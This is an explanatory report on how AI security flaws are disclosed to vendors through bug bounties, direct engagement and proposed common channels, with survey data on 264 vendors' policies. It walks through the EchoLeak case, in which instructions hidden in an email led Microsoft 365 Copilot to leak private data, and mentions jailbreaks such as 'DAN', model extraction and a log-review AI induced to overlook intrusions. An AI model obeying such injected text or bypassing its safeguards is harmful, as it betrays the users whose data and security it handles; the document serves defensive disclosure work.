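# Bug Bounties and Direct Engagement in the Disclosure of AI Security Flaws

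## How flaws in AI systems are reported to vendors

Software companies depend in part on academics, security firms and hobbyists who look for security flaws in their products on their own initiative. The industry has settled customs for how these outsiders report what they find, how the company responds and when the public learns about the flaws. AI companies have applied much the same customs to chatbots and AI assistants, but the customs suit these products less well.

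*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy." The word "flaw" also covers violations of a safety policy, such as a chatbot giving a distressed user dangerous advice.

### One report, from discovery to publication

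Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could make Copilot leak this data. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the attacker's instructions. Its answer then passes private data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the method against customers, so the only known thefts were Aim's own tests.

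A researcher who finds a flaw can report it through several channels. Many vendors run a vulnerability disclosure program, which publishes an address and rules for reports but promises no payment. A bug bounty program also pays for some reports. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to federal agencies from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes bounties as payment for "valid and impactful findings of certain types of vulnerabilities", and each program specifies which products and kinds of flaw it accepts. A researcher can also go to a government coordinator, such as CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which aims to have the agency, vendor and reporter publish simultaneously, or can post the finding publicly. People have often disclosed AI flaws less formally. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework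 to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that people either email a developer and never hear about the matter again or shame the company on social media.

Aim Labs reported privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives vulnerability reports for Microsoft's products. Researchers who test a live product may break anti-hacking law or the vendor's terms of use, so a good disclosure policy includes a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within the rules. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, offers model wording in which the supplier "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research." How far such promises cover AI testing is less settled.

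Staff then triage the report, a first review to decide whether it is valid, how severe it is and who must act. The CISA guide suggests contacting the researcher within two to three business days and keeping reports out of the customer support queue, where they tend to get lost. Microsoft publishes a severity table specific to AI. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data with no action by that user, as with EchoLeak, and as Important if the theft requires at least one click. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the case as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

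Severity ratings, usually given on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, are less exact than they look. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (High). Both rated the attack as needing neither an account nor any help from the victim. Where a program pays by severity, a difference of that size can change the reward.

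The vendor must then assign the problem to a team. EchoLeak got past a classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule about where images may load from. The model also did not reliably distinguish an email's content from its user's wishes. A triager could plausibly send such a report to the team that builds the product, the one that trains the classifier or the one that trains the model, and that choice largely determines what kind of fix results. Reddy and Gujral describe mostly product changes. Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to prevent Copilot from accessing external messages in some contexts.

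Microsoft had begun remedial work by April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. By contrast, when a prompt injection flaw was found in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, organizations running their own copy stayed exposed until they upgraded. The public record at CIRCL, a Luxembourg security center, lists the corrected releases as 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A server-side fix protects everyone at once, but outsiders can confirm it only by testing again. This is one reason the CISA guide advises vendors to share a fix with the researcher for validation.

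Vendors that pay for reports do so after accepting them as valid. Reddy and Gujral's timeline of EchoLeak lists no payment, but TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft thanked Aim Labs. The GitLab reporter used a bounty program on HackerOne, a company that runs such programs for others, and the record includes a thank-you to him by username. Rewards have become substantial. OpenAI now offers a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its core products and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

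On June 11, 2025, Microsoft issued its advisory and Aim Labs published its research. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The flaw also received an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalog Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the catalog is meant to let many parties be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. The program authorizes organizations, including Microsoft, to assign the identifiers, so here the vendor numbered and scored a flaw in its own product. The entry's description, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, is one sentence long, so anyone who wanted to understand the attack had to read Aim's account.

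### Four kinds of AI flaw

EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads make it act for an attacker against its user. The attack does not depend on a mistake by the user, who may never notice it.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces what its safeguards should refuse. For example, users got ChatGPT past its content filters with the role-play prompt "DAN". Any resulting harm usually begins in the user's own session, and no other customer loses data.

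Model extraction targets the vendor's property. An attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working imitation. Microsoft calls this model stealing and gives the example of a "functionally equivalent copy" made only from the model's responses. It rates model stealing Critical when the model's design or weights (the numbers that training produces) are confidential.

An AI system can cause harm without an attacker, such as when it answers a sincere question with bad mental health advice. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel cite such advice as one of the harms already happening.

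These categories overlap. A successful jailbreak produces harmful output, and an injection can too. The label still matters because vendors define their scopes in these terms, and a mislabeled report may reach a team that does not handle it or a program that does not pay for it.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

A conventional bug usually recurs when the program receives the same input in the same state. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that works for the researcher may not work for the triager. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes well-written reports, with clear screen recordings, that the company's bounty staff could not reproduce. The staff could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behavior occurs only about once in a hundred attempts.

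A flaw that appears only some of the time can take many attempts to reproduce. If a behavior appears with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a hundred, a triager who tries twenty times has an 18% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires 299 attempts. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports on model output to state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. That would at least help a triager decide when to stop trying, but it would not account for changes in the system itself. Google's staff say that closely related models can answer the same query differently, and that an issue may vanish and return as a model's training changes. Some AI flaws are easier to reproduce. ShadowLeak, a leak in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research that resembles EchoLeak, worked in 100% of its finders' repeated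 tests.

Repairing AI flaws also differs from repairing conventional software flaws. Reddy and Gujral draw the contrast with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can defend against it by enforcing a strict format on the input. Plain language has no strict format, and an assistant that ignored everything in an email would be of little use for summarizing it. So the vendor filters text, separates outside content from trusted content, limits what the assistant can do, or retrains the model. Filters miss new wordings (Microsoft already had one for this attack), and Reddy and Gujral concede that separating outside content reduces functionality somewhat. For jailbreaks, Google's staff thought there might be infinitely many for any given model and that complete mitigation might be infeasible. A vendor that closes such a report has often made the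 attack harder or rarer but not impossible, so people can disagree about whether the next variant is a new finding or a duplicate.

A single technique may also work on several vendors' products. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". In his analysis, any system is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way to send data out. Ordinary software has shared flaws too, but they typically come from a common component, and every vendor can adopt a fix to that component. Copilot and Deep Research leaked in similar ways because they combined similar abilities, and Microsoft's fix did not protect OpenAI's users. Longpre and Appel find that many researchers never report the flaws they discover or tell only one of the affected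 developers. However, each additional party told makes a leak before publication more likely, according to the CISA guide.

### What each side wants

Money is a researcher's simplest motive. The OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* notes that there are also incentives not to report, "sometimes including cash", so a bounty competes with other buyers. Credit can matter as much as money, because being credited with a discovery helps a researcher's career or a security firm's sales, and a memorable name like EchoLeak helps the discovery become widely known. CERT/CC observes that branding a flaw does not make it more dangerous technically but can force a vendor to reorder its work. Many researchers want the flaw fixed because they or people they know use the product. Academics need to be able to publish. Everyone wants to avoid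 being sued or, in AI testing, losing the account they need for the tests.

Vendors want valid reports without having to do much work to pick them out from the rest. OpenAI's newest rules pay a bonus for high-quality reports, reasoning that a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration) helps engineers isolate the bug. A flaw that appears once in a hundred attempts is unlikely to qualify for the bonus. The work of reviewing reports can also halt a program. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on October 1, 2026, after what Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) describes as a wave of invalid, AI-generated submissions.

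Vendors also want time to fix flaws without embarrassment, which conflicts with researchers' wish to publish. Some companies fix a flaw and never mention it, which protects their reputation but denies the finder credit and leaves customers uninformed. The CISA guide advises against such silent fixes and against blanket non-disclosure agreements. Google's bounty staff describe their policy as "we buy bugs, not silence." Researchers who want a reward must give Google time to fix the problem, but Google does not claim control over what they disclose afterward.

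### The first AI bounties, 2023 to 2024

The rules and awards of the earliest programs have since changed. Microsoft began in August 2023 by extending its severity ratings to AI, so that outside researchers and its own engineers would have common terms for discussing impact (Microsoft, 2023). It also invited selected researchers to an AI security challenge. In October 2023, it opened a public AI bounty with awards of up to $15,000. The bounty covered the AI features of its Bing search engine, including Bing Chat, and their versions in the Edge browser and the Start and Skype mobile apps.

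Google announced rewards for flaws in its generative AI products in the same month. After a year it had received more than 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a change. If Google paid only for those, the average reward was a little over $2,000. The one-in-six rate was close to the rate across Google's whole bounty program, so in this small sample AI reports were no worse than others, at least within the scope Google had set.

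Google's bug bounty left out jailbreaks. Its staff faced the prospect of an endless supply of them and found it hard to judge the impact of something confined to a user's own session. They also found it hard to reward the first reporter when they could not be sure whether two jailbreaks were the same. Researchers kept asking for a wider scope. Google did not promise one, but it planned to give grants to specific researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognize duplicates. Such grants are a form of direct engagement, in which researchers deal with a vendor's security or model staff instead of only submitting to a report queue. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) found that, outside the bounties, people who wanted to report harms from AI still relied largely on ad hoc arrangements.

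## Three views on how vendors should deal with outside researchers

At the end of 2024, Google was paying a bounty for each accepted AI bug and planning grants to selected researchers for the flaws its bounty excluded. Bug hunters, bounty companies and academics disagree about whether vendors should rely mainly on bounties or grants, and some want vendors to follow common rules whichever they choose. Almost no one holds only one of these views, but the arguments for them rest on different premises.

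### Pay for demonstrated impact

The bug hunter Joseph Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that vendors should focus on the damage that follows an injection. He estimates, without a count to support the figure, that about 95% of the time the real vulnerability is what an application lets its model do after an injection, and the injection itself only delivers the attack. He imagines an email assistant open to the same kind of attack as EchoLeak, with three ways for private data to get out: the application loads an image from the attacker's server, the assistant sends an email, or the assistant requests a web page whose address contains the data. The developer can restrict where images load from, make the user approve outgoing mail, and let the assistant fetch only addresses that the user supplied. None of these fixes requires the model to recognize an injection. On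 this reasoning, a bounty program can pay for a data leak regardless of what caused it.

Google took a similar approach in October 2025, when it launched a separate bounty for AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but accepts attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. A prompt injection that causes such a leak would seem to qualify because of the leak. Rewards reach $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini Apps, and $15,000 for the same attack in a standard product, so researchers can see which products Google most wants them to test.

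Impact is harder to demonstrate when a model's output is partly random. Many conventional programs require an exploit that works at least half the time. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026), a commentator's guide to designing such programs, instead proposes requiring a success rate measured over at least 20 attempts, along with the model version, its settings and a log of one full success. An attack that works 8% of the time would fail the older test, yet an attacker who tries it on a thousand users can expect about eighty successes. A triager who makes 20 attempts has an 81% chance of seeing it work at least once. Small samples give a less reliable estimate of the rate itself. The guide's example of 12 successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%, which is a problem because the guide also recommends rewards that rise with the success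 rate.

Supporters also believe that researchers respond to money. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounties and advised the Pentagon before it launched its own, gives an example in a podcast, Wittes, Moussouris and Patja's *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (2024). Researchers already reported bugs in the Internet Explorer browser for free, but they held back bugs they found in a test version until the finished browser shipped, because Microsoft credited finders only in its security bulletins and issued none for test versions. As a result, Microsoft had to patch software that customers were already using. A bounty that opened at the start of the test period brought the reports in earlier. Moussouris designed the program and is not a neutral witness, but she claims only that the money changed when these researchers reported bugs, not that it produced reports nobody would otherwise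 have sent.

An open program can also reach people whom no vendor would think to invite. Just over half of the hunters at Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, are aged 18 to 24, according to IT Brew, and the company has recruited in gamer chatrooms and on Reddit. In an article for Infosecurity Magazine, HackerOne argues that companies relying on the same few AI models to find bugs will share blind spots, while thousands of independent people will approach the search in different ways. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, makes a similar case in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, where she says that AI is taking over the discovery of common flaws and human researchers are moving to more strategic work. HackerOne sells bounty programs, so it profits if companies believe this. Sprague also says that nearly 90% of the company's researchers use frontier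 models themselves, which weakens the diversity argument somewhat, since many of them presumably use the same models.

HackerOne's figures are also inconclusive. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers earned more than $47 million on the platform in half a year, up more than 25% on the year before, which shows that customers are still paying for reports. It also reports that customers cut the time they take to fix critical flaws by roughly 70%, but their backlog of unfixed critical flaws grew because reports arrived even faster.

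Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports some support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute, neither of which sells bounties. They said that programs OpenAI and Anthropic had recently opened for safeguard bypasses could be a useful strategy. Those programs pay for jailbreaks, however, so they define impact more broadly than Google does.

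People who favor paying for impact concede several exceptions. Thacker describes an AI system that reviews security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write text into the logs may get the system to ignore a real intrusion. Restricting the system's powers would not help, because the harm is a missing alert. Thacker would count the injection itself as the vulnerability in this case. Moussouris warns in TechFinitive's *Don’t panic, says Katie Moussouris* that discarding low-severity bugs is dangerous, since attackers can combine several of them. tianpan.co proposes paying extra for such chains, but that only helps when one researcher has found every bug in the chain.

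HackerOne now receives so many plausible, machine-written reports that it has begun to review those from researchers with a record of valid findings first. It admits in the article that others wait longer. They include talented newcomers, whom an open program is supposed to reach.

### Engage directly

Fewer advocates present direct engagement as a complete alternative to bounties. The case for it comes mostly from researchers who found report queues unworkable and from vendors that work with chosen researchers while also running bounties.

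The main complaint is that too many people handle each report. In a platform-run program, the researcher writes to a triager who works for the platform. If the triager accepts the report, the vendor's security team reviews it and then passes it to the people who can change the product or the model. Information may be lost at each handover.

A platform's triager often lacks the researcher's setup. Joshua Rogers (2025), in *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories*, describes reporting a critical flaw in software that the browser company Opera had published for managing access to servers. Reproducing it required installing the software, a database and a login directory. A Bugcrowd triager closed the report as not reproducible and wanted a video. By Rogers's account, Opera had not yet seen the report. He wrote to the developer, who fixed the flaw. Bugcrowd then objected that the code change was older than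 the submission, by about six and a half hours according to the timestamps it gave. This seems to conflict with Rogers's order of events unless he filed more than once. Opera's team eventually ruled the software out of scope and paid nothing. This is one angry man's account, and it concerns conventional software. But Rogers had also spent two years handling Opera's bounty reports, and it is even harder for a triager to recreate the conditions in which a flaw appears when the flaw is in a language model.

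Thacker complains that bug bounty program managers see "prompt injection" in several reports and close all but one as duplicates, even when the bugs need different fixes. He says that he and other hunters have lost money this way, and that developers have set the wrong priorities. He advises naming a report after the bug's effect, such as an assistant sending email without permission, so that the title shows how the bug differs from others.

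The model team needs technical context that a bounty report may not contain. At Google, bounty staff try to reproduce an issue or generate logs before they pass it to a product team. For problems with a model's output, the company prefers the feedback buttons inside its products. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* explains that these buttons capture details its AI safety teams need for diagnosis, such as the user's context and the model version. So Google accepts part of the complaint, since it has built a way to reach the model team without going through the bounty queue.

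Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried that route in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgment. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In their experience, drawing attention to a jailbreak has required personally reaching out to contacts on the right teams.

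Even when a report reaches the model team intact, the team may not treat it as something to fix. tianpan.co describes AI teams that close reports as "expected probabilistic behavior" and calls this the most common way for a program to fail, though it gives no figures. It recommends setting a deadline for reducing the harm with a filter or a limit on the model's tools, without waiting for retraining.

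Small losses add up over several handovers. If one valid report in ten were wrongly dropped at each of three handovers, 27% of valid reports would never reach anyone able to act on them. These numbers are only illustrative, but HackerOne also writes that programs stall while confirming a flaw, judging the threat it poses, routing it and setting its priority. HackerOne concludes that platforms should sort reports better, whereas a supporter of direct engagement would have the researcher talk to the person who fixes the flaw.

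### Paying for instances or for attack classes

Paying a fixed price per bug also affects what researchers choose to explain. Suppose one technique works against ten of a vendor's products and the program pays $2,000 for each accepted report. A researcher who files ten reports earns $20,000. A researcher who explains the technique in a single report earns $2,000, and loses the chance to earn the other $18,000 if the vendor then repairs the common cause. A strict triager might instead merge all ten reports as duplicates. Then both researchers earn $2,000, and the one who worked out the general technique is paid nothing for the extra work.

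How many flaws a set of reports describes depends partly on who will fix them. The team that builds the application would count the three leaks in Thacker's email assistant as three bugs. The team that trains the model would count them as one weakness, because all three happen when the model obeys text that it should only read. A bounty program will therefore pay three times if it counts fixes in the application, but only once if it counts weaknesses in the model. Hunters such as Thacker have good reason to prefer counting application fixes, but that method rewards nobody for working on the underlying weakness.

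Bounties can pay for techniques, as Microsoft's did long before chatbots. Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013) announced a bounty of up to $100,000 for a new way to defeat the protections built into the latest version of Windows, so that the company could improve security "by leaps, instead of one vulnerability at a time." James Forshaw, a researcher at Context Information Security, won the full sum that October. Moussouris (2013), in *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty*, explained that a new technique helps Microsoft build defenses against an entire class of attack, which makes individual bugs less useful to attackers. A Microsoft engineer had already found a variant of Forshaw's technique. A strict first-finder rule might have disqualified him, but Microsoft paid in full because his submission was of high quality and outlined further variants.

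Forshaw said in TechSpot's *Microsoft awards $100,000 to single researcher in Windows 8.1 bounty program* that such rewards let researchers spend time on security in depth instead of chasing a "total vulnerability count." Microsoft also paid for defensive ideas, initially offering up to $50,000 for one submitted with a qualifying attack. Its *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* (2018) listed a maximum of $100,000 for a defense, the same as for an attack.

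This precedent counts against the claim that only direct engagement can reward deep work, but it rests on few submissions. When Forshaw won, Microsoft's new programs had paid out just over $128,000 in total, and he had received $109,400 of it. Microsoft also had an expert panel to judge whether a technique was new, and the protections under attack were well defined. Google could not reliably tell whether two jailbreaks were the same, which was part of its reason for turning to grants. tianpan.co suggests paying five to ten times as much for a new kind of AI attack as for a known pattern, but a program first needs some way to tell them apart.

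Google has since tried working with researchers in person. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports, about half as many as its AI bounty received in its first year. The count doesn't measure how serious the reports were. The invited researchers were also still working within a bounty program, so the event supports combining the two methods more than replacing one with the other.

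A per-bug price doesn't pay for other work a vendor may want from the finder, such as explaining the attack to engineers, checking the repair and suggesting how to stop the next variant. Sprague says that HackerOne's researchers test fixes, so platforms can organize at least some of this. In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, Moussouris calls bounty hunting "speculative labour" because only the first person to find a bug gets paid. She says very few people can find the most serious vulnerabilities, and most of them would rather have a contract or a full-time job. If she is right, offering steady work may attract them more than raising the reward.

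Moussouris mainly criticizes the companies. Many fix one bug at a time and never ask why they keep making the same kind of mistake, which she described to Wittes and colleagues as "bug bounty Botox." She thinks a company should prevent and find as many bugs as it can itself, then use a bounty for whatever it missed. Her view only partly supports direct engagement. A researcher who talks to the engineers is better placed to point out a recurring mistake, but her own remedies are better internal security and, eventually, legal liability for software makers. She has interests here too, since her firm, Luta Security, advises companies on disclosure programs, and Anthropic engaged her in 2026 to assess the US government's case against two of its models.

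Good contacts also cannot make up for a shortage of engineers. According to a summary in *The Tyranny of Optimization and the Stability of Automated Governments*, Moussouris (2026) gave the example of FFmpeg, an open-source video project that received valid AI-found bugs from Google faster than it could patch them.

FAR.AI has professional relationships with many developers, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the experience uneven because the labs listen but dispute how severe the flaws are, decide alone when to fix them and do not promise to act. Researchers without such contacts do not get a hearing.

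### Set common rules that no vendor controls

Some critics object that both approaches leave the vendor in charge. The vendor sets the scope, grades the report, chooses when to repair the flaw and often controls what the finder may publish. Each of these decisions affects its reputation, so it has a conflict of interest. Longpre and Appel place evaluators on a spectrum of independence, from a company's own staff through contractors to researchers with no contract at all. Direct engagement tends to move a researcher toward the middle of that spectrum. They want vendors to work with researchers who have no contract as well, and to let them report anonymously.

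Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two reasons a vendor might grade reports unfairly. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an incentive to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. They may also fear that a written record of a known danger would help someone sue them for negligence. These incentives don't establish that any lab has marked down a report because of them. Barton-Cooper once sent a serious jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply, but an understaffed safety team could explain that equally well.

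Barton-Cooper and Gleave also compare two programs at Anthropic. People who report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons must keep them confidential. People who report certain cyberattack jailbreaks may tell other affected vendors, and may publish once they have agreed on timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government had reacted to a reported jailbreak. The subject matter may also play a part, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the model that revealed them is fixed. In either case, Anthropic set different publication terms for similar discoveries, and researchers had no say in them.

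A vendor can pay a bounty for a flaw without telling the public about it. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub all paid a researcher for injection flaws in their coding tools but issued no public advisories or CVEs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Customers had to learn about the flaws from the researcher.

The argument for common channels is strongest for transferable flaws, which recur across several vendors' systems. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, and it may also work on other vendors' models. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs." A vendor has little reason to pay someone for warning its competitors, and its confidentiality terms may discourage the warning. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination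 Center that would pass each report to everyone it affects, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services and app makers, and set a date for publication. They admit that listing those parties is difficult, because companies don't always tell the public when they build general-purpose models into products.

Some reports point to a fault that no vendor can fix alone. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, by an organizer of the public AI red-teaming contests at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes an experiment with bounties. Participants earned money for statistical evidence that a model violated its model card, the document that sets out what it should and should not do. The hackers enjoyed it, but some reports could reveal a gap in the standard tests or in the model card without showing a flaw in the model, for instance when a standard set of malicious coding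 tasks omitted a new type of attack. The organizer concluded that companies could not handle such reports one by one, and proposed a shared, public classification of what models are for and what they must refuse.

Bounty companies do not necessarily oppose any of this. A co-author of the paper behind Longpre and Appel's proposals argues on Bugcrowd's website for legal protection for researchers, a central coordinator and bounties with a wider scope. The paper's 34 authors include people affiliated with HackerOne, Google and Microsoft, although an employee's signature does not commit the company.

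Supporters of a central channel acknowledge that it could leak flaws before they are fixed. Longpre and Appel note that early disclosure is riskier when a flaw is transferable, because one leak exposes many systems. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, says in Computer Weekly that as few people as possible should know about a bug before the fix. She was criticizing laws that require companies to notify governments, but a center holding unrepaired universal jailbreaks would also attract spies and criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would address this risk with identity checks, a limited embargo and rules on what submitters may reveal.

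The coordinator would also not be fully independent, because under the plan the participating labs would pay the bounties and help write the severity scale. It could notify a lab and publish how long the lab took to act, but it could not order a fix without legal authority. FLARE-AI, an early tool for sending AI reports into CERT/CC's process, likewise depends on labs choosing to take part.

### Four disputed questions

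The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could help answer.

1. **What counts as a flaw?** If most serious harm takes the form of leaks or unauthorized actions that a triager can verify and a product team can block, paying for impact covers most of the ground. Direct engagement gains if serious harm often comes from model behavior with no clean repair in the product, as with the log reviewer that overlooks an intrusion. The case for common definitions would improve if vendors turned out to classify the same behavior differently, so that a report's validity depended on where the researcher sent it.

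2. **Does money buy quality or volume?** Bounty supporters need to show that higher rewards bring more severe, valid reports for each hour of triage. A rise in total submissions would not be enough. If extra money mostly brings repetitions of known attacks, while the best finders work by contract or invitation, vendors should spend it on those relationships. It is also possible that legal protection and the freedom to publish matter more to researchers than the price, which would favor common rules.

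3. **Does direct contact change outcomes?** The useful measures are how soon a vendor repairs a flaw and how often variants still work afterward. Comparing researchers who have contacts with those who don't would be misleading, because the well-connected probably bring better findings. Direct engagement needs an advantage that remains when the reports are of similar quality. If none remains, an efficient queue is cheaper. If contact helps but only insiders can get it, that is an argument for a channel open to everyone.

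4. **What may researchers test and publish?** Vendors could reasonably keep control if their own safe harbors already let people test the risky parts of a product and publish within a reasonable time. Evidence that private cooperation gets dangerous flaws repaired before attackers learn of them would favor direct engagement. Common rules would have the better case if vendors use their terms to bury findings, or if a promise to one vendor stops a researcher from warning the next.

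## Which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities

The CERT guide's definition of a vulnerability includes violations of an implicit security policy, so it could cover almost anything a chatbot does that its maker would not want. Vendors' disclosure policies are narrower and vary in scope, so a report that earns a bounty from one company may be out of scope at another.

### A survey of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, compares how AI companies' policies treat these flaws. The University of Edinburgh researchers drew their sample from product lists in nine AI categories that the market research firm Gartner keeps for corporate buyers. After merging duplicates, they had 264 vendors, from OpenAI and Google to makers of coding assistants and data-analysis platforms. They looked for each vendor's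 policy in the security contact file that many websites publish, on bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and through search engines.

The search found 168 documents, and 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in theirs. For those vendors, the researchers sorted 422 passages by theme and used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes between December 2018 and August 2025. Two of the researchers separately coded a random sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

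Of the vendors, 96 (36%) publish no way for outsiders to report flaws of any kind. Another 40% pay for reports, 16% run a disclosure program without payment, and the remaining 21 vendors give only a contact address. Only 18% of all vendors mention AI risks, though 48% of those that make models do.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. The 46 proactive vendors tell researchers which AI flaws they accept or where to send them. The 115 silent vendors have some way to report flaws but have added nothing about AI. Piao and colleagues label the remaining 103 restrictive, which makes most of them sound more hostile than they are, since 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. The other seven, under 3% of the sample, explicitly refuse AI reports, and one of them, the digital bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

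Even among the proactive vendors, few give clear guidance. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain their criteria with definitions, examples or conditions. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or the names of attacks to their existing lists, so a researcher can't tell how these vendors will judge a borderline report.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has no such mention in its policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Another 49 vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Both platforms have added AI categories to their submission forms, but a researcher who selects "prompt injection" still may not know whether the vendor will accept the report. Vendors can also ignore a serious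 finding. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier group that warned several companies about an invisible-character attack on their commercial language models. The group received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

For vendors that do address particular AI flaws, the study counts how often each kind is in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
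|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection comes up only 14 times in a sample of 264 companies, so the 10-to-4 split is a poor estimate of how the whole industry would treat a report. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors nearly always accept a flaw when they describe it by the security goal it breaks, such as keeping one customer's data from another (29 times out of 32 across all such categories), but they disagree more when they describe it by the method of attack.

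EchoLeak was both a prompt injection, which some vendors exclude by name, and a breach of data access, which none of them exclude. The vendors' policies therefore give some support to Thacker's advice to title a report after its effect.

The near-even split on harmful output may partly reflect how the category is defined. It combines offensive or misleading text with "insecure output", where a model's answer is dangerous to the software that receives it. A vendor could sensibly accept reports of insecure output but exclude reports of offensive or misleading text.

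Vendors accept reports of model extraction more readily than reports of any other model-specific attack. Piao and colleagues think this is because extraction puts the vendors' intellectual property at risk. Only one vendor accepts reports of hallucination, which mostly hurts users. Self-interest is an obvious explanation for the difference, but a stolen model is also much easier to recognize as a security failure than a wrong answer is.

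The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage and may miss data leaks that vendors quietly repair, so the comparison can't establish which harms are most common. It does show that someone who finds an AI failure like those in the news will usually have no bounty program to report it to. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems, but don't go as far as asking them to pay for the reports.

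All of this evidence comes from published rules. The researchers could not see private programs or watch triagers apply the rules to real reports.

### Reports sent to a separate address

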